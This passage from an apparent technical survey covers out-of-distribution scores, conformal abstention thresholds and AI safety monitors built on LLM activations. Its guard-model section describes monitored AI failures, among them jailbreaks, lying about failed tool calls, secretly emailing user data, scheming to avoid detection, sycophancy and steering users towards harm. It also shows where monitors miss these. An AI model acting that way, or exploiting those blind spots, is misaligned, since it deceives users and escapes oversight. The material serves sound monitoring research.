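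For linear regression the spread has an exact formula, which Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, use as a building block. Let the rows of X be the n training activations and let y hold their labels, 1 for true and −1 for false. Assume that the labels have a noise variance of σ² and that, before seeing any data, each weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of τ². After training, the weights have a mean μₙ and a covariance Σₙ:

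Σₙ = (XᵀX/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹

μₙ = Σₙ Xᵀ y/σ²

A new activation x gets a score of xᵀμₙ, with a predictive variance of

xᵀ Σₙ x + σ²

The second term is noise in the labels and is the same for every input. The first comes from uncertainty about the weights. If the activations are centred on zero and C = XᵀX/n is their covariance, we can rewrite it as

xᵀ Σₙ x = (σ²/n) · xᵀ (C + λI)⁻¹ x, with λ = σ²/(nτ²)

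This variance is a squared Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage, multiplied by σ²/n. With σ² and τ² fixed, it doesn't depend on the labels y, so it contains no more information about mistakes than a distance does.

We return to the two-dimensional case, with variances of 4 and 0.25 and no correlation. We assume 100 training activations, σ² = τ² = 1, and labels that give μₙ = (0.25, 0). Then Σₙ is diagonal, with entries of 1/401 and 1/26.

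| Activation | Score | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Variance from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 1 | 4 | 0.04 |
| (4, 2) | 1 | 20 | 0.19 |
| (4, 20) | 1 | 1,604 | 15.4 |

An ordinary probe would treat all three activations alike because they get the same score. The variance from the weights is close to the squared distance divided by 100. Adding the label noise gives standard deviations of 1.02, 1.09 and 4.05, which nearly hides the difference between the first two activations. A flag should therefore use only the variance from the weights.

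Unlike plain Mahalanobis distance, the formula works when the reference set has no variance in some direction. Suppose all 100 activations come from affirmatives and have a second coordinate of 0, while negation moves an activation to (4, 2). The second diagonal entry of Σₙ is then τ², so the variance from the weights is 4.04 when τ² is 1 and 0.44 when τ² is 0.1. The builder's choice of τ² therefore determines how much such a direction adds to the variance, much as the shrinkage setting α determines how much it adds to a plain distance.

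A logistic probe can use this variance to lower its confidence. A standard approximation divides the score by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance from the weights. A score of 3 normally gives a probability of 0.95, but this falls to 0.79 if v is 10 and to 0.62 if v is 100. The system can abstain when the probability is close to 0.5, without a separate distance threshold.

The factor of 1/n limits this protection. An activation 100 standard deviations from the training data has a squared distance of about 10,000. With σ² = 1 and 1,000 training statements, v is about 10 and the probability is still 0.79. With 100,000 statements of the same narrow kind, v is about 0.1 and the probability returns to 0.95. The extra statements reduce the uncertainty about the weights, but v is calculated on the assumption that the same weights apply to every input. A new construction can break that assumption,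 and a Bayesian probe will then be wrong with a small variance. The distance before division by n is safer for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, built a related probe for classification. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, and its kernel specifies how strongly the values at two points go together. Their kernel is v·cos θ, where θ is the angle between two activations after adding a constant 1 to each list of numbers, and v is here the variance before any training. If the probe has seen one activation and learned its value exactly, the variance at a new one is

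v(1 − cos² θ)

The variance is 0 when the two directions are the same, 0.75v when they are 60 degrees apart and v when they are at a right angle. It never exceeds v, however long the activation is, so this probe is more like a distance score with length normalisation than like the regression above.

The probe distinguishes doubt due to a fuzzy label from doubt due to a lack of evidence. People disagree about whether an olive is a fruit, for example, and in one demonstration the probe gave olives a 57% chance of being fruit, with high confidence in that figure. It then learned a made-up word, "blicket", from a picture of an olive in a martini glass, and gave an olive on a tree a 91% chance of being a blicket, with little confidence. The second answer looks more certain if only the probabilities are compared, so a builder who wants warnings about unfamiliar inputs also needs the probe's confidence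 in each probability.

Wang and colleagues tested OOD detection only on images. The familiar images were computer-generated shapes or ImageNet photographs, and the OOD images were uniform random noise. The Gaussian process probe matched the best existing method on each task. Mahalanobis distance did worse, possibly because there were fewer training examples than dimensions. Random noise is very different from a photograph, so these results give little idea of how the probe would respond to a smaller change, such as a "not" added to a sentence.

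On text, Dakhmouche and colleagues used Bayesian regressions less directly. They fitted one set of regressions to questions that the language model answered correctly and another to questions it got wrong, with each set predicting a layer's activations from those of the previous layer. They then used how well each set fitted a new answer to predict whether the answer was right. On MMLU, their best versions reached AUROCs of 0.812 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.829 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.809 and 0.650 for the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. But a sparse linear probe on the raw activations reached 0.811 and 0.829, so the Bayesian regressions added almost nothing. The training and test questions both came from MMLU, so the experiment did not test how the regressions respond to unfamiliar inputs.

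## Setting the abstention threshold

A distance score only orders inputs from familiar to unfamiliar. To act on it, a builder has to choose an abstention threshold, above which the system withholds the probe's answer. Builders usually pick an acceptable false alarm rate, say 1%, and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of familiar inputs exceed.

### A formula or held-out sentences

If familiar activations follow a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution with a known mean and covariance, their squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of d squared independent standard normal variables. The builder can then set the threshold without further data, using standard software to find the value that 1% of these squared distances exceed. For d = 4,096, that value is about 4,309.

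In practice the builder has to estimate the covariance from reference activations, which inflates the distances of new sentences. With 8,192 reference activations, the squared distances of new sentences roughly double, so a cut-off of 4,309 would flag every familiar sentence. Even with 100,000 reference activations, the false alarm rate is about 34%.

Activations that aren't quite Gaussian cause a similar problem. Suppose the covariance is exactly right, but a random factor with a standard deviation of 5% stretches or shrinks each activation's displacement from the mean. The share of familiar inputs that exceed the cut-off then rises from 1% to about 31% in 4,096 dimensions, but only to about 1.5% in 20 dimensions. The chi-squared cut-off is therefore usable as a rough guide after PCA reduces the activations to so few dimensions.

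An empirical quantile needs neither assumption. The builder sets aside some familiar sentences as a calibration set, scores them, and sets the threshold at the value that 1% of the scores exceed. This works for any score, including the nearest-neighbour score and the local outlier factor, which have no standard distribution.

The calibration sentences must not be used to fit the score. Sentences used in the fit have artificially small Mahalanobis distances, so with 8,192 reference activations, a threshold taken from them would again flag nearly everything. For the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1, that threshold would be 0, because each reference activation is its own nearest neighbour.

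Near-duplicates cause a milder form of the same error. If "Paris is in France" is in the reference set and "Paris is in Spain" is in the calibration set, the second sentence scores lower than a sentence about a new city would. Splitting the data by city is safer than splitting it by sentence.

### The conformal p-value

Conformal inference turns the empirical quantile into a test with a guarantee for a finite number of examples. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, fit a score on one part of the familiar data and calibrate it on the rest. With n calibration inputs and a score s that is high for unfamiliar inputs, the p-value of a new input x is

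p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 5/1,000 = 0.005. At the 1% level, the system flags every input with a p-value of 0.01 or less, including this one. Equivalently, it flags every input that scores above the tenth-highest calibration score.

The guarantee depends on the new input being exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 inputs is equally probable. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 (ignoring ties), so it has exactly a 1% chance of being in the top ten. This holds regardless of how the activations are distributed or how good the score is.

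The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself. Without it, an input that scored above all three inputs in a calibration set of three would get a p-value of 0, which is far too strong a conclusion from so few examples. Counting the new input makes the smallest possible p-value 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration inputs, so a 1% level needs at least 99 calibration inputs and a 0.1% level needs at least 999.

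### What the 1% covers

The false alarm rate of 1% is an average over all the calibration sets that the builder might have drawn. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes such guarantees as weak for this reason, since a deployed system has only one calibration set and keeps using it. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the actual false alarm rate for a given set, based on earlier work. For a continuous score it is a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is 1% of n + 1, rounded down. From this we can work out how often a nominal 1% turns out to be more than 1.5%:

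| Calibration inputs | Chance that the actual rate exceeds 1.5% |
|---|---|
| 99 | 22% |
| 999 | 7% |
| 1,600 | 3% |

So 99 calibration inputs are enough to use the formula, but they don't give much confidence in the result. A builder with 999 can flag only inputs that score above the sixth-highest calibration score, which leaves about a 7% chance that the actual false-alarm rate exceeds 1%. Bates and colleagues also derive adjusted p-values that, with a probability the builder chooses, are valid at every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a probability of 90%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038. With either correction, the flag catches fewer out-of-distribution inputs.

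Exchangeability can fail even when the text stays the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) used conformal prediction to produce sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, with a threshold meant to include the right answer 90% of the time. They changed only the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's output probabilities, and the quantization, which stores the model's numbers in fewer bits. For eight small models in one fixed deployment setting, calibrating the threshold in that same setting produced sets that contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. Calibrating it in the other eleven settings lowered that rate to 63.9% on average and 50.8% at worst.

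The drop probably overstates the danger for a distance score, because the failures were concentrated at low temperatures, and temperature doesn't change the activations of a given text. But aggressive quantization made the failures worse, and quantization does change activations. Liu and colleagues found that 8-bit storage somewhat weakened Mahalanobis distance, so a builder who compresses the language model should recalibrate the threshold. If several versions are in use and the system can't tell which one produced an activation, it can apply the highest of their separate thresholds, as Doula and Mühlhäuser do. That keeps the false alarm rate within the limit for every version, but the system misses more out-of-distribution inputs.

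Choosing a threshold doesn't guarantee any rate of catching new constructions. If the "distance" were a random number unrelated to the input, the conformal p-value would still give a false alarm rate of 1%, but the flag would catch only 1% of the conditionals. A good catch rate requires a score that separates unfamiliar constructions from familiar ones, and measuring that rate requires examples of unfamiliar constructions.

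### A million inputs

When unfamiliar constructions are rare, most flags can be false alarms even at a low false alarm rate. If 0.5% of a million inputs use a new construction, a threshold that catches 20% of those and flags 1% of the rest produces 1,000 correct flags and 9,950 false alarms.

| | Inputs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| New construction | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Familiar | 995,000 | 9,950 | 985,050 |
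| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,950 | 989,050 |

Only 9% of the flagged inputs use a new construction, and the probe still answers on 80% of all inputs that use one. The score need not be bad to produce these results. If both groups have normally distributed scores with equal spread, flagging 20% of the inputs with a new construction and 1% of the others corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85.

A stricter threshold makes a larger share of the flags correct but misses more inputs that use a new construction. With the same score and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the system flags about 1,270 inputs, and 21% of them use a new construction. That is only 270 of the 5,000 such inputs.

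When each review costs money, it may make more sense to limit the share of flags that are false than the share of familiar inputs that are flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false flags in a batch of m inputs to at most q. It sorts the p-values from low to high, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k·q/m, and flags the first k inputs. The p-values aren't independent, because they all depend on one calibration set, but Bates and colleagues proved that the limit still holds on average over calibration sets.

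The procedure needs a lot of calibration data when unfamiliar inputs are rare. With 1,000 inputs in a batch and q = 10%, a lone unfamiliar input must have a p-value of 0.0001 or less to be flagged, which requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs. The procedure also can't make up for a weak score. In the million-input example, a threshold at which only half the flags are false would catch fewer than 30 of the 5,000 new constructions.

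### Weighing errors against reviews

An unfamiliar input is only a problem if the probe gets it wrong, so the threshold should depend on errors as well as unfamiliarity. A risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off by plotting, for each threshold, the error rate on the inputs the probe still answers (risk) against the fraction of inputs it answers (coverage).

In the earlier example, the error rate is 5% on the 900 familiar statements and 60% on the 100 unfamiliar ones. A perfect OOD detector lowers the risk from 10.5% to 5% at 90% coverage. Below that coverage the curve is flat, because only familiar statements remain and the detector can't separate right answers from wrong ones among them. A score that catches 40 of the unfamiliar statements and wrongly flags 45 familiar ones gives a risk of 8.6% at 91.5% coverage. Withholding 85 answers at random leaves the risk at 10.5%.

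The risk is an average over everything the probe answers, whereas the decision to move the threshold depends on the answers near it. If coverage rises from c₁ to c₂ and the risk changes from r₁ to r₂, the error rate of the added answers is

(c₂·r₂ − c₁·r₁) / (c₂ − c₁)

An answer should be withheld if its probability of being wrong, multiplied by the loss from an error, exceeds the loss from a review. If an error is 20 times as bad as a review, the threshold belongs at the score where the error rate reaches 5%.

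Suppose the probe in the million-input example is wrong on 60% of new constructions and 5% of familiar inputs. The 10,950 reviews would find about 1,100 errors, so they are worthwhile if catching an error is worth more than the effort of about ten reviews. Reviewing 10,950 inputs at random would find about 580 errors. The flag roughly doubles the number of errors found per review, and this describes its value more fairly than the 9% or the AUROC does.

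The calibration set isn't enough to choose the abstention threshold, because it contains only familiar sentences. The builder can use them to estimate how many false alarms a threshold will cause, but measuring the error rate on unfamiliar inputs requires labelled examples of such inputs. Without those, the builder will usually set the threshold by how many flagged inputs people can review. Even a false alarm rate of 1% means about 10,000 reviews per million inputs.

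### Separate thresholds for lengths and constructions

A single threshold for all inputs can have an acceptable false alarm rate overall but a high one for some kinds of input. Suppose the calibration set has 900 short sentences and 100 long ones, and the score is a sum over tokens, so long sentences score higher. If the threshold flags the top 1% of scores, all ten flagged sentences may be long. The threshold then flags about 10% of familiar long sentences and almost no familiar short ones. It may also miss a short sentence with a new construction, which would have to score as high as the top long sentences to be flagged.

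Comparing each input only with calibration inputs of about the same length fixes this. The guarantee then holds within each length band, but each band needs its own 99 calibration inputs for a 1% level. It also makes sense to group inputs by language, since a monitor calibrated mostly on English may flag harmless Swahili text.

Grouping by construction is riskier. If the probe's training data include conditionals, giving them their own threshold stops the system from flagging them merely because they are less common than plain statements. But with only 30 conditionals for calibration, the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or about 3%. And if the probe has never trained on conditionals, a system with a threshold calibrated on them will flag only 1% of them, however inaccurate the probe is on them. A construction should get its own threshold only after the builder has checked that the probe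 is accurate on it.

### Probes that abstain

Several recent probes can abstain, mostly based on the probe's confidence rather than on distance. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) classifies statements as true, false or neither. Its method, sAwMIL, trains a linear probe for each class, reads every token instead of only the last one, and converts the three outputs into probabilities. The "neither" examples use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

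A conformal step then decides which labels to keep. In the 2025 version of the paper, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give each candidate label y the score

(1 − (p_y − highest probability among the other labels)) / 2

and keep the labels that score below a threshold, set so that 90% of calibration statements keep their correct label. The probe answers only if exactly one label remains. Suppose the threshold is 0.4. Probabilities of 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither give scores of 0.25, 0.75 and 0.80, so the answer is "true". Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 0.475, 0.525 and 0.575, so no label remains and the probe abstains.

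Whether a set is empty depends on the probe's outputs, not on how far the activation lies from the training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's interpretation of an empty set as a sign that the input is too unusual to classify is therefore true only in a limited sense. They also added a conformal step to an ordinary two-class probe, with a score of e^(−s) for "true", where s is the signed distance from the boundary between the classes. This score falls from 0.05 at s = 3 to 0.000006 at s = 12, so an activation far beyond all the training examples counts as an especially typical true statement.

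The results fit this explanation. On statements about word meanings, with the 14-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen2.5, the two-class probe with conformal intervals recognised only 7% of the "neither" statements, and labelled 31% of them true and 62% false. sAwMIL, which had trained on "neither" statements, recognised 98%. It abstained on only 1% of the "neither" statements, 5% of the true ones and 8% of the false ones, so the improvement came from the added class, not abstention. The training data also included negations, all with a simple "not", so these results don't show how sAwMIL handles a new construction.

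Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, apply a linear probe to the last prompt token's activations to predict what the language model will do, such as refuse, before it writes anything. On held-out data, they find the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions at or above the threshold are correct. If the probe's confidence is below that threshold, or if no threshold qualifies, the system doesn't use the prediction and the model writes its answer as usual.

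The same 90% accuracy target led to very different coverage. When predicting whether Llama-3.1-8B would answer or decline, the probe made predictions on 83% of a set of harmful and harmless requests, but on only 44% and 15% of two sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Coverage was typically about 4% for predicting whether the model would be unsure of its answer. The probes met the target when predicting refusals, but their accuracy fell as low as 84% when they predicted whether the output would follow a required data format.

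Ashok and May tested probes whose confident predictions replaced the model's written reasoning. This cut computation by 65% on average, with no overall loss of accuracy. When they trained and calibrated the probes on datasets other than the one in the test, computation fell by 81% and accuracy by 2.3% on average. The larger reduction in computation means that the probes deferred less often. The two averages cover different sets of tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is worrying because a confidence threshold should make a system more cautious on new data.

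*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) bases abstention on density. Its verifier assesses whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. It describes each reasoning trace by how the activations change from layer to layer and from step to step, plus some related measures. A kernel density estimate then measures how similar this description is to the training examples by placing a small bump of probability on each example and adding up the bumps. The verifier abstains if the density is too low.

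To keep the error rate of its verdicts below 25%, SIFT had to abstain on 51% of traces. The traces on which it abstained differed from the rest:

| | Abstained | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 412 | 287 |
| Involved a change of language | 38.2% | 12.4% |
| Involved a change of language model | 41.7% | 15.1% |
| Final answer was correct | 48.1% | 67.3% |

These shares imply that SIFT gave a verdict on only about 24% of the traces with a change of language, compared with 58% of the others. The density score therefore responded to large shifts. But translation changes nearly every token, so this is little evidence that the score would respond to a new construction within one language.

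Low density did not predict error consistently. The risk was 6.3% at 25% coverage, 20.3% at 45%, 33.5% at 85% and 32.1% at 100%. By the formula for added answers, the 15% of traces with the lowest density had an error rate of about 24%, below the average for all traces. The most unfamiliar traces were thus easier to judge than many of the moderately unfamiliar ones. These figures are uncertain because another analysis in the paper gives a risk of only 7.7% at 70% coverage, which doesn't fit them.

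Abstaining on difficult traces raises a detector's accuracy on the remaining ones without improving any verdict. Suppose a verifier is right on 90% of short English traces and 60% of long or translated ones, and half the traces are of each kind. Its accuracy is 75% if it answers on every trace and 90% if it abstains on the long or translated half. Mohammad and colleagues acknowledge that SIFT's verdicts cover an easier half of the data, while the detectors in their main comparison answered on every trace. When they compared SIFT with a simpler detector at the same 70% coverage, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

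## Tests of safety monitors that add a distance score

A guard model is a classifier that flags unsafe conversations between a user and a language model. Like a truth probe, it can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs. Several research teams have therefore added a distance score to a guard model and counted how many more harmful conversations the combination catches.

### Seven failures left out of the training data

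Most guard models have already trained on a wide range of known failures, so it is hard to find an unfamiliar one to test them on. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, instead trained their own guards on about 85,000 conversations that deliberately leave some failures out. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests the guards on seven of these failures:

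- *Jailbreaks*: prompts written to get around a model's safety training.
- *Missing-tool deception*: the assistant reports that a function call succeeded when it failed, or pretends that a function exists.
- *Hidden tool calls*: the assistant secretly does something extra, such as emailing the user's data to a stranger.
- *Insecure code*: the assistant writes a program with a security hole.
- *Scheming*: the assistant's visible reasoning plans harm and ways to avoid detection.
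- *Extreme sycophancy*: the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- *Controlling*: the assistant steers the user towards harmful choices.

For scheming, sycophancy and controlling, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, and only the reply is unusual. For the other four, the prompts are unfamiliar too. The test and training conversations overlap considerably in length, so a score can't succeed by measuring length alone.

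Each guard is a fine-tuned language model with a small classifier on top, which reads the last token's activation. It resembles a probe in that respect, but fine-tuning also changes the activations, whereas training a probe leaves the language model as it was. Feng and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to the guard's final-layer activations for safe training conversations, computed the Mahalanobis distance of each new conversation, and added the two scores:

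combined score = guard score + λ · distance

They chose the largest λ that did not lower recall (the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags) on familiar kinds of harm. They set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. Neither choice used the unseen failures.

The table gives the recall of monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. For the perplexity score, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on safe conversations.

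| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing-tool deception | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
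| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The paper reports the average of all eight sets, including the familiar kind of harm. On the seven unseen kinds of failure alone, adding Mahalanobis distance raised recall from 31.3% to 38.1%. Recall improved greatly for jailbreaks, but the monitor still missed over 97% of the missing-tool deceptions and over 98% of the insecure code.

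Perplexity failed on the tool calls because it averages over tokens. In one example, the user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Only a few tokens are surprising, and the rest of the conversation dilutes them in the average. Perplexity did better than Mahalanobis distance on sycophantic replies, which contain surprising flattery throughout.

Adding Mahalanobis distance raised the average for all six models in the study, by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points. With both scores added, a monitor built on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average recall of 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a guard model about 20 times larger that used neither score.

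The gain depends heavily on the threshold. In a separate set of results, which differ slightly from those above, adding Mahalanobis distance to the Gemma guard raised average recall from 33.7% to 34.9% at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, and from 44.1% to 56.3% at 2%. The combination reached about the same average recall at a 1% false alarm rate as the guard alone did at 2%.

More varied training data sometimes helped much more than the distance score did. When Feng and colleagues trained the Gemma guard on six of the seven failures and tested it on the seventh, recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% for scheming and from 0.6% to 30.7% for missing-tool deception. Most of the gain for missing-tool deception came from the similar set of hidden tool calls, which raised recall to 28.4% on its own. Recall for insecure code reached only 1.9%, so this approach also leaves gaps that a flag would need to cover.

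### What fine-tuning does to the activations

Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest Qwen guard along two principal components to see why the distance helped more on some failures than on others. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, running from safe to unsafe. The sycophantic and controlling conversations lay along the same line, so their activations looked almost familiar. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that don't matter within its training set.

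The tool-call and code conversations lay away from the line, and adding the distance score increased recall on them by the largest factors, but from a starting point near zero. For this guard, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, while recall on jailbreaks rose by 22 percentage points.

The weighted sum may explain why activations so visibly off the line mostly went unflagged, since a very negative guard score can offset a large distance. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 4. A familiar safe conversation with a guard score of −5 and a distance of 60 gets a combined score of 1. A conversation with insecure code might have a guard score of −9 and a distance of 110, for a combined score of 2. The monitor wouldn't flag it, even though its distance is far outside the familiar range. The paper reports results only for the sum, so we can't tell how many of these conversations the distance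 alone would have flagged. For a probe that is confidently wrong, a separate abstention threshold on the distance is safer than a sum.

The collapse matters for syntax because changing a request from active to passive voice doesn't change whether it is safe. Training a guard to classify safety therefore does little to keep the two versions apart in its final layer, and a distance computed there may barely differ between them. RoBERTa's loss of word-order information during fine-tuning supports this.

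A truth probe usually reads a model that hasn't been fine-tuned for the task, so it may avoid this problem. But when Feng and colleagues used the original Gemma model's last-token activations to compute the distance, average recall rose from 38.8% to only 39.4%, compared with 44.8% for the fine-tuned guard's activations. Fine-tuning may sharpen differences related to harm and blur others, in which case a benchmark of harmful conversations would show only the benefit. None of the MOOD test sets changes only the grammar, so the benchmark can't show whether the original activations would be better for detecting a new construction.

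### Flagging harmless Swahili

Feng and colleagues measured false alarms on unfamiliar but safe conversations by machine-translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. They kept the threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The Gemma guard alone flagged none of the translations. With perplexity added, it flagged 10.9%, and with Mahalanobis distance added, 98.4%. If 1% of a service's safe conversations were in Swahili, adding Mahalanobis distance would roughly double its total false alarm rate, from 1% to 2%.

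Translation keeps a text's topic, so the distance responds to more than topic. But a change of language is a far bigger shift than a change from active to passive voice.

Adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the reference set reduced the false alarms. The monitor then flagged 7.6% of the translations, and average recall on the original test sets stayed at 44.8%.

A little arithmetic shows how so few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose Swahili shifts every activation by δ along one direction, in which n reference activations have a variance of v. The shift adds δ²/v to the squared distance. Adding m Swahili examples to the reference set increases the variance along that direction and moves the mean slightly, so the shift now adds

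n·δ² / ((n + m)·v + m·δ²)

The reduced contribution is always less than n/m, however large the shift. With 40,000 reference activations, a contribution of 10,000 falls to about 1,670 with 20 Swahili examples and to about 196 with 200.

The formula ignores whether a conversation is harmful, so the added examples also lower the scores of harmful Swahili conversations, which Feng and colleagues did not test. The guard raised no false alarms in Swahili, but this doesn't show that it can distinguish harmful from safe conversations in that language, since a guard that scored every Swahili conversation as safe would also raise none. A better test would also translate the harmful conversations and count how many the monitor flags before and after the repair.

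The same risk applies to a truth probe. Adding 20 conditionals to the reference set lowers the distance scores of later conditionals but leaves the probe unchanged, so the system would answer more of them without being any more accurate on them. The builder should also add labelled conditionals to the probe's training data and check its accuracy on other conditionals before adding any to the reference set.

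Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested a repair that uses harmful examples as well as harmless ones. Their score sorts safe training examples into 50 to 200 clusters and measures how far a new input lies from the centre of the nearest one. With a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe inputs, it flagged between 12% and 92% of two new harmless collections, depending on the language model. They then used labelled examples to rescale the scores separately in each cluster:

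new score = a · old score + b

where each cluster has its own a and b. This reduced the false alarm rate on the new collections to at most 4.1%. The AUROC for separating harmful inputs from all harmless ones, familiar and new, rose from between 0.27 and 0.75 to at least 0.96.

The repair worked because the harmful inputs and the new harmless ones were concentrated in different clusters. They may have separated this way because they came from different datasets. A harmful and a harmless request with the same unfamiliar construction might fall into the same cluster, and changing b would then raise or lower both scores equally. The repair used 1% of the harmful data, or roughly 3,100 examples. With about ten harmful and ten harmless examples, the AUROC reached 0.73 to 0.89.

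### Several scores on the same activations

Chen, Kur and colleagues also compared distance and density scores under the same conditions. They fitted each score to safe examples only, using activations from the last token of the language model's reply. The harmful test data covered requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on both safe and harmful examples.

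| Language model | AUROC: Mahalanobis | AUROC: mixture | AUROC: probe | Caught: Mahalanobis | Caught: mixture | Caught: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.982 | 26.4% | 34.3% | 87.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.993 | 45.8% | 66.4% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.972 | 40.9% | 38.1% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.993 | 45.8% | 63.9% | 95.7% |
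| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.990 | 42.1% | 72.5% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.861 | 0.983 | 64.1% | 62.4% | 94.2% |

The last three columns give the share of harmful inputs caught at a false alarm rate of 5%. The mixture's components are Gaussians with diagonal covariance matrices.

Neither density model, Mahalanobis distance or the mixture, was consistently better, and AUROC poorly predicted how many harmful inputs each one caught. On Ministral, Mahalanobis distance had a slightly higher AUROC than the mixture but caught 20 percentage points fewer harmful inputs. The clustering score averaged an AUROC of 0.904 on the five larger models, about the same as the mixture (0.903) and Mahalanobis distance (0.893).

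The probe was trained on the same kinds of harm that appeared in the test, so we can infer nothing from its lead about unfamiliar kinds. The lead does show that the activations contained the relevant information and that distance from safe examples was an inefficient way to extract it. *AdaptiveGuard* compared four scores on one set of prompts, and Mahalanobis distance did best, but those prompts differed so much in format from the familiar ones that we can infer little from the result about grammar.

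### When only the way of answering changes

The "quirky" language models of Johnston and colleagues answer correctly when the prompt contains a name from one group and use a faulty rule of thumb when it contains a name from another, so they can be used to test a monitor without changing the topic or genre. The reference set contained easy questions with names from the first group, while the test set contained hard questions with names from both groups, so neither subject nor difficulty revealed which group a test question came from.

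The average AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, all between 0.74 and 0.85, hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mistral: Mahalanobis | Mistral: local outlier factor | Llama: Mahalanobis | Llama: local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.925 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.899 | 0.889 | 0.907 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.857 | 0.848 | 0.936 | 0.919 |
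| Population of cities | 0.867 | 0.864 | 0.504 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.597 | 0.619 | 0.532 | 0.488 |

The scores were good at detecting the faulty way of answering on arithmetic, but they were close to chance on Llama's other tasks. We can learn little from the failures on questions about hemispheres, science or whether one sentence follows from another, because Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two groups of names on those questions. It had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, but the scores still didn't detect it.

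A flaw in the population task may explain its result. The correct answer was "true" for every easy question and for none of the hard ones, so this large shift in the labels may have masked the smaller one. The sentiment task had no such extreme imbalance, so it is the clearer failure.

In an earlier version of the task, the name Alice marked all the correct answers and Bob marked all the faulty ones. Johnston and colleagues suspected that the detectors were responding to the names, so they introduced 16 names for each behaviour and used none of the reference set's names in the test. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, detection became easier only on modular addition, and on other tasks it often became much harder. A test of syntax needs the same precaution, because if every passive sentence in the test mentions a city that the reference set lacks, the score may be detecting the city.

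The scores also did not single out wrong answers. With Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer by luck and 0.79 on questions where it gives the wrong one. With Llama, the values were 0.75 and 0.71. The distance reflected a different context or way of processing the question, whether or not that led to an error.

One measurement predicted fairly well where detection would work. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the two groups' mean activations by the total variance:

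separation = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / (sum of the variances in all directions)

No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The main exception was the science questions, which had extremely imbalanced labels, like the population task. In the theoretical example, where a negation shifts activations by 5 standard deviations along one of 4,096 equally variable directions, the ratio is about 0.006. The calculated AUROC for that example is 0.58, which agrees with the poor detection measured at ratios below 0.01.

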